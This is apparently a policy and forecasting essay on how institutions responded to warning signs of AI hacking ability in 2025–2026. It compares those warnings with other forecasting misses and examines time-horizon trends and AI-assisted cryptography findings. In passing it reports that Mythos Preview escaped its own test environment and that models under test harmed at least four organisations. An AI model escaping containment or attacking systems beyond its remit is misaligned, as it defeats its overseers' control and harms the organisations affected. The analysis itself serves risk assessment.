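|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Anthropic | Partly | A few break-ins | One shared hearing in Congress |
| Mexican attacks, February 2026 | Gambit Security | No | Nine agencies, hundreds of millions of records | Little in Washington |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Yes | None | Urgent meetings in several countries |
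| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Sysdig | No | One victim | Little in Washington |
| Models under test, July 2026 | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Yes | At least four organisations | Letters from Congress and fifteen states |

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* emphasises the speaker's authority, arguing that the July disclosures drew a response partly because leading AI companies stressed that they mattered, while the Mexican and JadePuffer reports came from firms that few policymakers follow. The Hugging Face case fits this explanation. GTG-1002 doesn't, because Anthropic was the speaker in both November and April, yet many practitioners accused it of advertising in November. An AI company's name may help a warning spread, but it evidently isn't enough to produce a response.

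The costly-act explanation fits all five events. A company that sells AI gives up revenue when it withholds a model, so it should be more willing to do so for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. Suppose it would withhold a dangerous model 50% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time. Withholding would then have a likelihood ratio of 10, enough to raise a security manager's belief that the model is dangerous from 10% to just over 50%. A routine announcement, with a ratio of about 1.2, would raise it only to about 12%.

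But Anthropic may have given up less than it seems by withholding the model. The decision brought enormous publicity, and the model needed so much computing power that the company might have struggled to serve everyone anyway. Some people also remembered that OpenAI had at first withheld GPT-2. If a company would withhold a harmless model 25% of the time for reasons like these, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the manager's estimate ends at 18%. OpenAI's admission in July is a cleaner example, since a company has little to gain by inventing an attack by its own product.

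Vividness explains less than one might expect. The Mexican attacks drew little response in Washington, even though stolen records of domestic violence victims are about as vivid as harm from hacking gets. A machine escaping from a laboratory is a better story, yet few people noticed when Anthropic's system card reported that Mythos Preview had got out of its own test environment before April. That escape did no known harm to another company, so it isn't a perfect comparison with July, but it suggests that someone has to draw people's attention to a vivid fact.

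An official summons best explains the banks' behaviour. Whatever her views on AI, a chief executive will go when the Treasury Secretary summons her. The summons works like Grace's person in the vest. It can't explain why the Treasury acted, but it may explain how the reaction spread, since each government that held an urgent meeting made it less embarrassing for the next to hold one.

These comparisons rest on only five events, two of which drew a strong response. There are ten ways to choose two events from five, so a factor that was present in two events but had nothing to do with the response would still match it perfectly one time in ten. Anyone who tries four unrelated factors like this has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one perfect match. Knowing which acts worked also makes it easier to label those acts "costly".

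Mythos Preview had also made politicians more alert to AI and hacking by July, so OpenAI's disclosure might have drawn a weaker response a year earlier. Of the four explanations, the costly act has slightly more support than the others. The clearest finding is that officials did not respond in proportion to the harm.

### Evidence that stopped at the wrong desk

The news about JadePuffer could not persuade most people because they never heard it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that it hardly got beyond specialist security outlets, and that even most people who work on AI policy missed it.

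The same thing can happen inside a single organisation. *It was in the system card* (Bax, 2026) argues that the organisations involved in the July incidents had measured their models' abilities accurately and published the results. But capability findings and containment decisions were in different documents, with different teams, on different schedules. Bax calls this a failure "to route what was seen into the decision that mattered".

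His argument applies at least as well to a bank. Its security team may follow AI research closely, while the people who approve its budget hear about the subject once a quarter, if at all. In such a bank, the premise that the evidence was received holds only for the security team. The April announcement reached both groups at once.

### Whether the reaction was overblown

Several practitioners thought the alarm itself was the mistake, according to a Reuters analysis from May that Insurance Journal carried as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Isaac Evans, who runs Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but saw a big gap between practitioners and policymakers. He thought the response was unjustified given what people knew about how such abilities would carry over to real attacks.

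A vulnerability researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than his field could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was deciding which ones mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, noted that ransomware gangs could already finish an attack in under an hour, and that most threats still did not involve AI.

CSIS similarly calls fears of autonomous attacks "understandable, but misplaced", because AI has mostly made existing methods faster and cheaper. Attackers used no malicious software in 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025, and many logged in with stolen passwords. A bank that spends its money preparing for AI-written zero-days while neglecting its login controls therefore remains exposed to a common method of attack.

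Critics also charged that the announcement was marketing. Reuters observed that Anthropic's framing and choice of partners raised the company's stature along with the perceived threat. That is true, but a company can profit from a warning that is also correct. Rob Wiblin notes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Anthropic had published cryptographic hashes of its unreleased findings. That would be an odd risk to take for publicity, because everyone would find out if the vulnerabilities did not exist.

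Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had made an alarming video about Mythos Preview in April. He put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%, and withdrew his claim that it could "break into almost any computer on Earth". He still defended a strong response. Even if the model was not much better than others, he wrote, "we were sleeping on AI and cyber" and the announcement made people pay attention. The response should depend on how much damage the models can do, regardless of which company's model gained the most in April.

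The critics were probably right that most criminals could do little more in May than in March, since few of them had access to anything like Mythos Preview. But the same Reuters analysis mentions Google's announcement on 11 May that a major cybercrime group had used AI to find an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale. And if, as the critics argued, AI had for a year or more been finding more bugs than anyone could fix, then the governments that panicked in April had good reason to worry but should have started sooner, and much of what changed that month was how much attention they paid.

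### What organisations and governments did next

Banks held meetings, and by 12 May, according to Reuters, IT staff at large and small banks were also working to fix scores of weaknesses in their systems.

The American government focused on the AI companies. In early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models after safety testing. In June President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their public release. Fatimah reports that Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos models that month over security concerns, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

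Such measures can give defenders time, but defenders still have to install the patches. A government can call a handful of AI companies in an afternoon, while millions of organisations have to update their computers, including hospitals and water utilities that no minister will contact directly.

The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, addressed this larger group. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 23 June that the alliance expected AI models specialised for cyberattacks within months and wanted whole organisations and society to respond. The warning was of little use as a forecast, because Anthropic had announced a model that could already write browser exploits overnight eleven weeks earlier. It was more useful to a security chief who had believed the trend since January and needed a budget, because she could now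 show her board a warning from five governments instead of her own opinion.

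## Other forecasting failures compared

In June 2026 the Five Eyes told organisations to act on a trend that had been publicly visible for a year. People have been just as slow to act on public evidence in fields unrelated to hacking, and they have also prepared for dangers that never came. These cases give some idea of which premises of the negligence charge tend to fail.

A bank acts by patching its computers, while someone who only makes forecasts acts by changing a number. The premises otherwise apply to both in the same way.

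There are few AI cases to choose from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. People also remember dramatic misses better than dull successes, so the cases below can show how forecasts fail but not how often they do.

### A mathematics test with almost no history

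In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on four AI tests. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems that his group had released. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting website Hypermind predicted the highest score any AI system would reach on each test by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

When Jacob Steinhardt organized a forecasting contest in 2021, the record on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, well outside their 90% range. They had not expected scores to reach 52% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

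Google published the model responsible, Minerva, on 30 June itself. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) puts the record before Minerva at 7%. If Google had published the model a day later, the forecasts would have been slightly too high.

The forecasters had some obvious excuses, since the prize money came to about $20 per person per question and Hypermind's form stopped them from entering very wide ranges. But Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, considered his own prediction poor and thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a better form. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 score, with no limits on the range. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

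The forecasters had seen the public evidence, but researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, so there was no trend to extend. The best warning came from other tests such as LAMBADA, where the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. Someone who asked how quickly scores on new tests usually rise, instead of how hard the problems looked, would have given a high score on MATH a better chance, though probably still below 50%.

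The forecasters had more warning the following year but were still too low. They had also underestimated the first year's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with questions from school to postgraduate level, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. In July 2022, Steinhardt wrote publicly that Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023, 72.5%, was too low again, because combining the strengths of two published models would already give 74.2%. Hypermind took forecasts for another month after that. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, far outside the forecasters' range for the second time.

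Forecasters could have done better with the same information. Steinhardt published his own forecasts for 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Negligence therefore describes Hypermind's second MMLU forecast quite well, although the only loss was prize money. One reader wondered whether some of the entries were old forecasts that people had never updated, which would make the failure partly a delayed response.

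### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six very hard problems each year for the best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its 169 participants when an AI would win a gold medal there. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the subject experts 8.6%. These forecasts correspond to 5.4 and 3.5 bits of surprisal, well above the 1.74 bits for the weapons question in the AI Digest survey.

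Both groups also underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. These four underestimates are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent mistakes would be, because the same general improvement in language models was behind all of them.

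Two people who had thought hard about the Olympiad question were also surprised. In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if an AI won gold, because his probability was twice as high. Yudkowsky won, though a 16% chance still meant odds of about five to one against gold.

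Christiano explained that the bet was weak evidence of anyone's skill at extending trends, since there was "no trend to extrapolate". He also expected luck to matter, because in some years a contestant can win gold by solving only four problems, and a few of the problems suit computers. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, two days after OpenAI published its own. Willison (2025) points out that both models scored 35 out of 42 and solved every problem except the sixth, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and that forecast looks much better.

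By 2025 an attentive reader had far more evidence. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, noted that no AI had yet won gold and asked, "Could this be the year?" A forecast made in 2022 shows how little people knew three years ahead, but it isn't evidence that the medal came without warning.

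Experience with the Olympiad did not prevent further surprises. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) says she decided within months that this prediction was wrong, though the case turned out to be more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### A virology test that nobody had run

In the next case, experts lacked evidence because nobody had collected it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. Respondents predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. Most respondents expected this after 2030.

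According to Time, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team. This happened within a few months of the survey, so the forecast was off by at least five years.

The experts put a date in the 2030s on a milestone that o3 reached after the survey, but another model had already reached an easier one. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median individual virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of them on matched questions.

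Anyone could have paid to use Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, but no respondent could have looked up how it compared with a virologist. Even the companies may not have known, whereas Anthropic had the decisive results for Mythos Preview and kept them internal for six weeks. The remedy in the virology case is to run the tests earlier, which is far easier than persuading experts to be less sceptical.

The mistake mattered because the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the best team. The experts expected AI to do that in the 2030s, but it did so before the institute published the survey, so by their own estimates the risk had already increased fivefold. They also thought safeguards on AI models and checks on synthetic DNA orders could bring the risk most of the way back down.

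A later survey from the same institute found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in building a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

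The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed, and 5.2% did. Without AI, the forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. Each group had about 76 people, so four succeeded with AI and five without. The trial therefore found no sign that AI helped, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the AI group, while the superforecasters expected 16%.

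Experts in one survey underestimated how well AI would answer questions about laboratory work, and a different group in another survey then overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner do the work. Anyone who responded to the first error by expecting more of AI in general would have made a worse forecast on the second question. Similarly, someone who read in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had written 181 browser exploits in a test could not infer from that count how many hospitals criminals would break into.

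### COVID-19

The charge of negligence fits the response to COVID-19 much better than it fits any of the AI cases. Officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The authorities confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and on 23 January they locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million. On 24 January *The Lancet* published an account of the first 41 hospital patients, six of whom had died. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest formal alert at the time, on 30 January. Most European countries and American states did not tell people to stay at home until the middle or second half of March.

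In January 2020 a government could still reasonably doubt what the evidence about Covid-19 meant. The World Health Organization had declared five international health emergencies since 2009, over swine flu, polio, Zika and two outbreaks of Ebola, and none had shut down a European country. A sixth declaration was therefore a fairly weak sign that Covid-19 would shut one down.

That excuse no longer applied once hospitals in northern Italy began to fill in the last week of February. Britain had the same virus and similar hospitals, and could see what was about to happen, but it locked down on 23 March, two weeks after Italy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report of November 2025 called the government's response "too little, too late". According to modelling it cited, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

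If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five, which is why one week mattered so much. Deaths come about three weeks after infection, which is time for seven doublings, so when the people infected on a given day begin to die, there are 128 times as many new infections a day as there were then. A minister who waited for the deaths to look serious was seeing the epidemic as it had been three weeks earlier, and the tendency to underestimate exponential growth would have made it harder to grasp how much infections had grown since.

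Some governments did act. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, the day the news came out. So the evidence was good enough for a government that was ready to use it. Many others lacked a plan they could start on weak evidence without much embarrassment or expense.

On 11 March the World Health Organization made a second announcement, calling the outbreak a pandemic. Unlike the January declaration, the term had no legal force, but many governments brought in their strictest measures over the next fortnight. It is hard to say how much the announcement contributed, because Italy had locked down two days earlier and cases were rising in many countries.

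### Solar power

Solar power forecasters had decades to respond, far longer than the weeks governments had in a pandemic. The International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of rich countries, publishes long-range scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. In the 2010 edition's central scenario, the world would reach 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015) reviewed the agency's record and found that the world reached that capacity in January 2015, nine years early.

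The agency raised its figures in later editions, but for years it did this by moving the starting point up to the latest total and projecting roughly flat annual installations from there, although installations had been growing fast.

Other modellers made a similar mistake about price. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23%, compared with an actual fall of 80%.

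Unlike the people who forecast MATH scores, the solar modellers had plenty of data. The trend was public and had held for decades, and the agency printed the historical figures in its own reports. Their forecasts were still too low year after year, so a shortage of evidence can't be the whole explanation for such underestimates.

The agency's defence is that its scenarios describe what would follow from the policies governments have adopted or announced, and are not forecasts. Governments then kept adopting stronger policies. This is a fair answer for one edition, but after ten years of misses in the same direction, a reader could reasonably ask for a scenario in which governments keep strengthening their policies.

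Manufacturers and some governments, notably in Germany and China, built factories and paid for solar panels without waiting for better scenarios, which is why the trend continued. The premise that people failed to act therefore applies to the forecasters but not to the industry. Similarly, vulnerability researchers had changed how they worked before April 2026, while banks and ministries had not.

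People can also greatly overestimate green technology, as the same participants did in the tournament that asked about the Olympiad. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the participants expected rapid progress from every clean technology because they had seen it in solar, though that is a guess.

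The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules, but both rules would have failed badly on MATH.

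### Alarms and forecasts that ran too high

In the AI Digest survey, the forecasters who underestimated hacking scores overestimated SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% when the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI found most of their reasons sound. Companies were training hard for this test, reasoning models suited it, and scores on most tests climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Together, models had solved 87% of the problems at least once, so the forecast was not absurd, although no single model had solved that many.

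The same respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. They followed AI closely and overestimated how much the public was thinking about it.

Driverless cars are the best-known case of a technology repeatedly predicted to arrive sooner than it did. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to ride in them within five years. Google's project, later called Waymo, gave rides to selected members of the public around Phoenix in 2017, with an employee in the driver's seat. It opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020. Brin was right if the 2017 rides count, and three years early if they don't. Elon Musk's April 2019 prediction of more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 was more clearly wrong,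 since there were none that year.

The public evidence behind Brin's optimism looked stronger than it was. In August 2012 Google reported that its cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. But American drivers report about one crash per 500,000 miles, so an average driver has a better than even chance of covering 300,000 without one. Google's cars also had someone ready to take over. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in RAND's *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, about a thousand times what Google had driven, to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers.

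The diagnostic premise failed for self-driving cars as it did for MATH, but in the other direction. A clean record over 300,000 easy miles was nearly as likely for a car ten years from being ready as for one two years away. A reader of Google DeepMind's reports in late 2025 had a similar problem interpreting a score of 11 out of 12 on hard single-skill challenges.

The technical forecast about election deepfakes was right, but the alarm was mostly wrong. In 2024, countries with about half the world's population held national elections. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce. The same month, someone used a clone of President Biden's voice in phone calls that discouraged New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary.

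The predicted flood of AI-made election misinformation did not follow. Meta reported in December that, around the major elections, AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that half of the cases were made with no intent to deceive. They also argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, for example by editing a video or giving an old photograph a false caption.

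Fakes had never been scarce, so making them easier to produce changed less than people expected. CSIS makes much the same argument about hacking, noting that many intruders simply log in with a stolen password. But the comparison is limited, because a propagandist can use a misleading caption instead of a deepfake, while a criminal without a password has no equally easy substitute for a working exploit.

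The warnings may also have done some good. In February 2024 twenty technology companies promised to detect and label deceptive AI content about elections. Nobody can test what would have happened without that promise. A danger that people prepare for and avoid looks just like one that was never real, so every list of false alarms, including this one, is somewhat unfair to the people who raised them.

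### The cases against the five premises

The table applies the premises to each case. For cases where people expected too much, the "Inaction" column shows whether they failed to act, and the "Obligation" column shows whether they should have done more.

| Case | Public | Diagnostic | Received | Inaction | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 forecast | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MMLU, Hypermind's second forecast | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
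| Olympiad gold, forecasts to 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virology test | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| COVID-19, from late February 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In most of Europe and America | Yes |
| Solar power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forecasters only | Disputed |
| Driverless cars | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Election deepfakes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The verdicts are judgement calls, and a different choice of cases would give a different table. In five of these eight cases the evidence was not diagnostic, and those are the same five in which people had no obligation to do more. Where the evidence was diagnostic, as it was for COVID-19 and solar power, the people who were late have little excuse.

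April 2026 resembles two of these cases. Evidence that AI could find serious flaws had been accumulating since autumn 2025, and curl and then Mozilla had confirmed it. A manager who still ignored it in March was in roughly the same position as the solar forecasters. Anyone using Opus 4.6's two browser exploits to predict the next model's count was closer to a MATH forecaster in 2021, who had a record score of 6.9% and no trend to extrapolate.

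### Cryptography in 2026

In the months after Mythos Preview, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. How people reacted can show whether they had learned to respond sooner.

The first big result was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits divides that work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

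HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). That is as fast as a response can reasonably be, but responding was also unusually easy. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no systems needed updating. The designers could also check the attack themselves, so there was no basis for an argument about marketing like the one that followed the April announcement.

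The article's title refers to the second set of results. RSA, a much older and widely used system, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into the two primes that produced it. Researchers measure progress on a public list of challenge numbers. In 2020 a team factored the 829-bit RSA-250. In 2026 the 862-bit RSA-260 was factored, and the 896-bit RSA-896 was factored 16 days later with Claude's help.

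Neither record threatens the RSA keys in ordinary use, which usually have at least 2,048 bits. The records are harder to interpret as a signal than HAWK, because they depend on how much computing people are willing to use as well as on better methods. Two records in 16 days might also partly reflect new interest in an old list.

Then, in early December, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause. It said that the findings posed no immediate threat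 to the public, and that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were building safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The people closest to the evidence acted sooner than they had in the spring. The companies went to the government before any known attack, and the agency asked for limits before the public knew there was anything to limit. But Anthropic had also privately warned officials in March, so going to the government early was less new than it looks. It is unclear whether the agency took HAWK as a warning or waited until the companies described something worse. If it waited, the public signals of July and September had little to do with its request.

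The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagreed with the request in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A pause helps only if someone uses the time to replace the weak systems.

There is little evidence yet on whether banks, hospitals and water utilities are doing that any faster. Many already had a reason to start. The American government published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures in August 2024, and that November it proposed in a draft plan to disallow RSA after 2035. A security manager who sets an earlier deadline because of HAWK and the factoring records would be acting on public evidence in good time. She would also be guessing, because the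 findings behind the companies' statement are secret and she cannot know which of her systems they affect.

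## Leading indicators: which measures gave warning, and how early

A leading indicator, a measure that changes before the thing it is meant to predict, would help a security manager estimate when AI will threaten her systems. Economists use building permits this way because builders apply for them months before anyone moves in. Several measures of AI hacking rose well before April 2026, but they help her only if she can work out a date from them.

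### Five tests for an indicator

Someone acting on a warning first needs enough lead time, which is the time between the warning and the capability's arrival. Anthropic's Firefox post came 32 days before the announcement, so a bank that takes 60 days to install a patch could not have finished installing one in that time.

A good indicator also has few false alarms, where it warns and nothing follows, and few misses, where the capability arrives without a warning. It is easy to do well on only one of these, since an indicator that always warns never misses anything. Google DeepMind's cyber alert, which was active for most of a year, came close to always warning.

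Someone should also have explained in advance why the measure ought to predict the capability. If 100 published measures were unrelated to hacking and each had a 5% chance of jumping in early 2026, about five would seem to have predicted Mythos Preview. Finally, both the measurement and the prediction need to be dated so that nobody can adjust them afterward.

Mythos Preview is a single event, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from it. It can still show whether an indicator failed to predict a date or stopped changing before the model arrived.

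### How researchers compute a time horizon

The time horizon comes closest to passing all five tests. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced it, METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software tasks. It then ran AI models on the same tasks, around eight times each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Models usually succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results:

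P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and a is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives a 50% success rate.

Suppose H is 60 minutes and a is 0.6. The model then has an 80% chance at a 12-minute task, a 65% chance at a 30-minute task and a 23% chance at a four-hour task, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. The gap is just as wide for real models. METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon for software at about three hours and its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without its success rate. The hours are how long the tasks take a human, and the model may be faster.

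Researchers find the doubling time by plotting the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. METR's paper reports a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied the method to hacking. The tasks ranged from terminal commands that take an expert a second to a competition puzzle that took the first successful team 25 hours. Peters found that horizons were doubling about every five months and the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. At that rate, the best models' horizon would reach an hour in the autumn of 2026.

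Peters, a software engineer who paid for the tests himself, published this on 2 July 2025, nine months before the Mythos announcement. He acknowledged the tests' weaknesses, including that he had used AI to help estimate most of the human times and had given each model one try per task. The small o4-mini model scored slightly higher than larger related models, which he attributed to chance.

### What the trends predicted for April 2026

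AISI had better data but was slower to publish it. In November 2025 it estimated that hacking horizons were doubling every eight months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* published a version of this estimate in December, giving eight months as the doubling time for performance "in some areas". In February 2026 AISI internally revised its hacking estimate to 4.7 months. By the time it published that figure in May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends. AISI also calculated from METR's results, excluding Mythos Preview, that software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

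A backtest shows how well these trends would have worked. It applies a forecasting method to data from before an event and compares the forecast with what happened. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 6.3 months later. With a doubling time of d months, the forecast for that day is

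16 minutes × 2^(6.3/d)

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Forecast for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 28 minutes |
| 5 months | Peters, July 2025 | 38 minutes |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 (internal) | 41 minutes |

Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six AISI tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell where the model's ability ended.

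AISI later estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of roughly two hours, with the same token limit. One model never failed an eight-hour task, but the estimate describes the frontier in general and comes from a curve fitted to many tasks, so failures on shorter ones lower it.

If two hours is about right, the fastest of the three trends predicted a third of the true figure. Going from 16 minutes to two hours takes 2.9 doublings. At 4.7 months each, models would have reached two hours in November 2026, the same month that Epoch AI's separate index of hacking tests gives for a model as good as Mythos Preview. The rate estimated by Peters, a hobbyist, gives December 2026, which is about eight months too late, and AISI's official eight-month rate gives September 2027, about 17 months too late.

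AISI presents its curves as descriptions of the past, not forecasts, and the backtest has several weaknesses. The 16-minute figure comes from AISI's May post, so a reader in the autumn may not have had it. If Sonnet 4.5's horizon had been 20 minutes instead of 16, the fastest forecast would rise from 41 minutes to 51. AISI found that leaving out any single model changed its 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That would put the forecast between 46 and 38 minutes. Neither change brings the forecast near two hours. AISI also has human timings for only a few of its six longest tasks, and it relied on experts' estimates for almost two-thirds of the whole set.

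Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's software results for 26 AIs and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. If hacking tasks behave the same way, nearly all of the first doubling would be relatively easy for a model that starts at 16 minutes, but that would not explain the two further doublings to two hours.

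The same extrapolation for software misses by less. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. By the April announcement, the seven-month trend would have put the horizon at about eight hours and the 4.2-month trend at about ten and a half, but METR measured more than 16.

Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, used this measure in January to forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. But the estimate's 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 4.2 months, going from the low end to the high end would take 15 months.

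### How the token limit changes the trend

A horizon also depends on how long the tester lets the model work. AISI's standard hacking tests stop a model after 2.5 million tokens, so that old and new models face the same conditions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a human needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts models off on the longest tasks first and can understate their horizon.

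When AISI raised the token limit to 50 million, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14.

Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the higher limit makes the trend about 60% steeper. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months under the low limit, it would double every 2.9 months under the higher one. Over the 6.3 months of the backtest, the horizon would grow more than fourfold instead of two and a half times.

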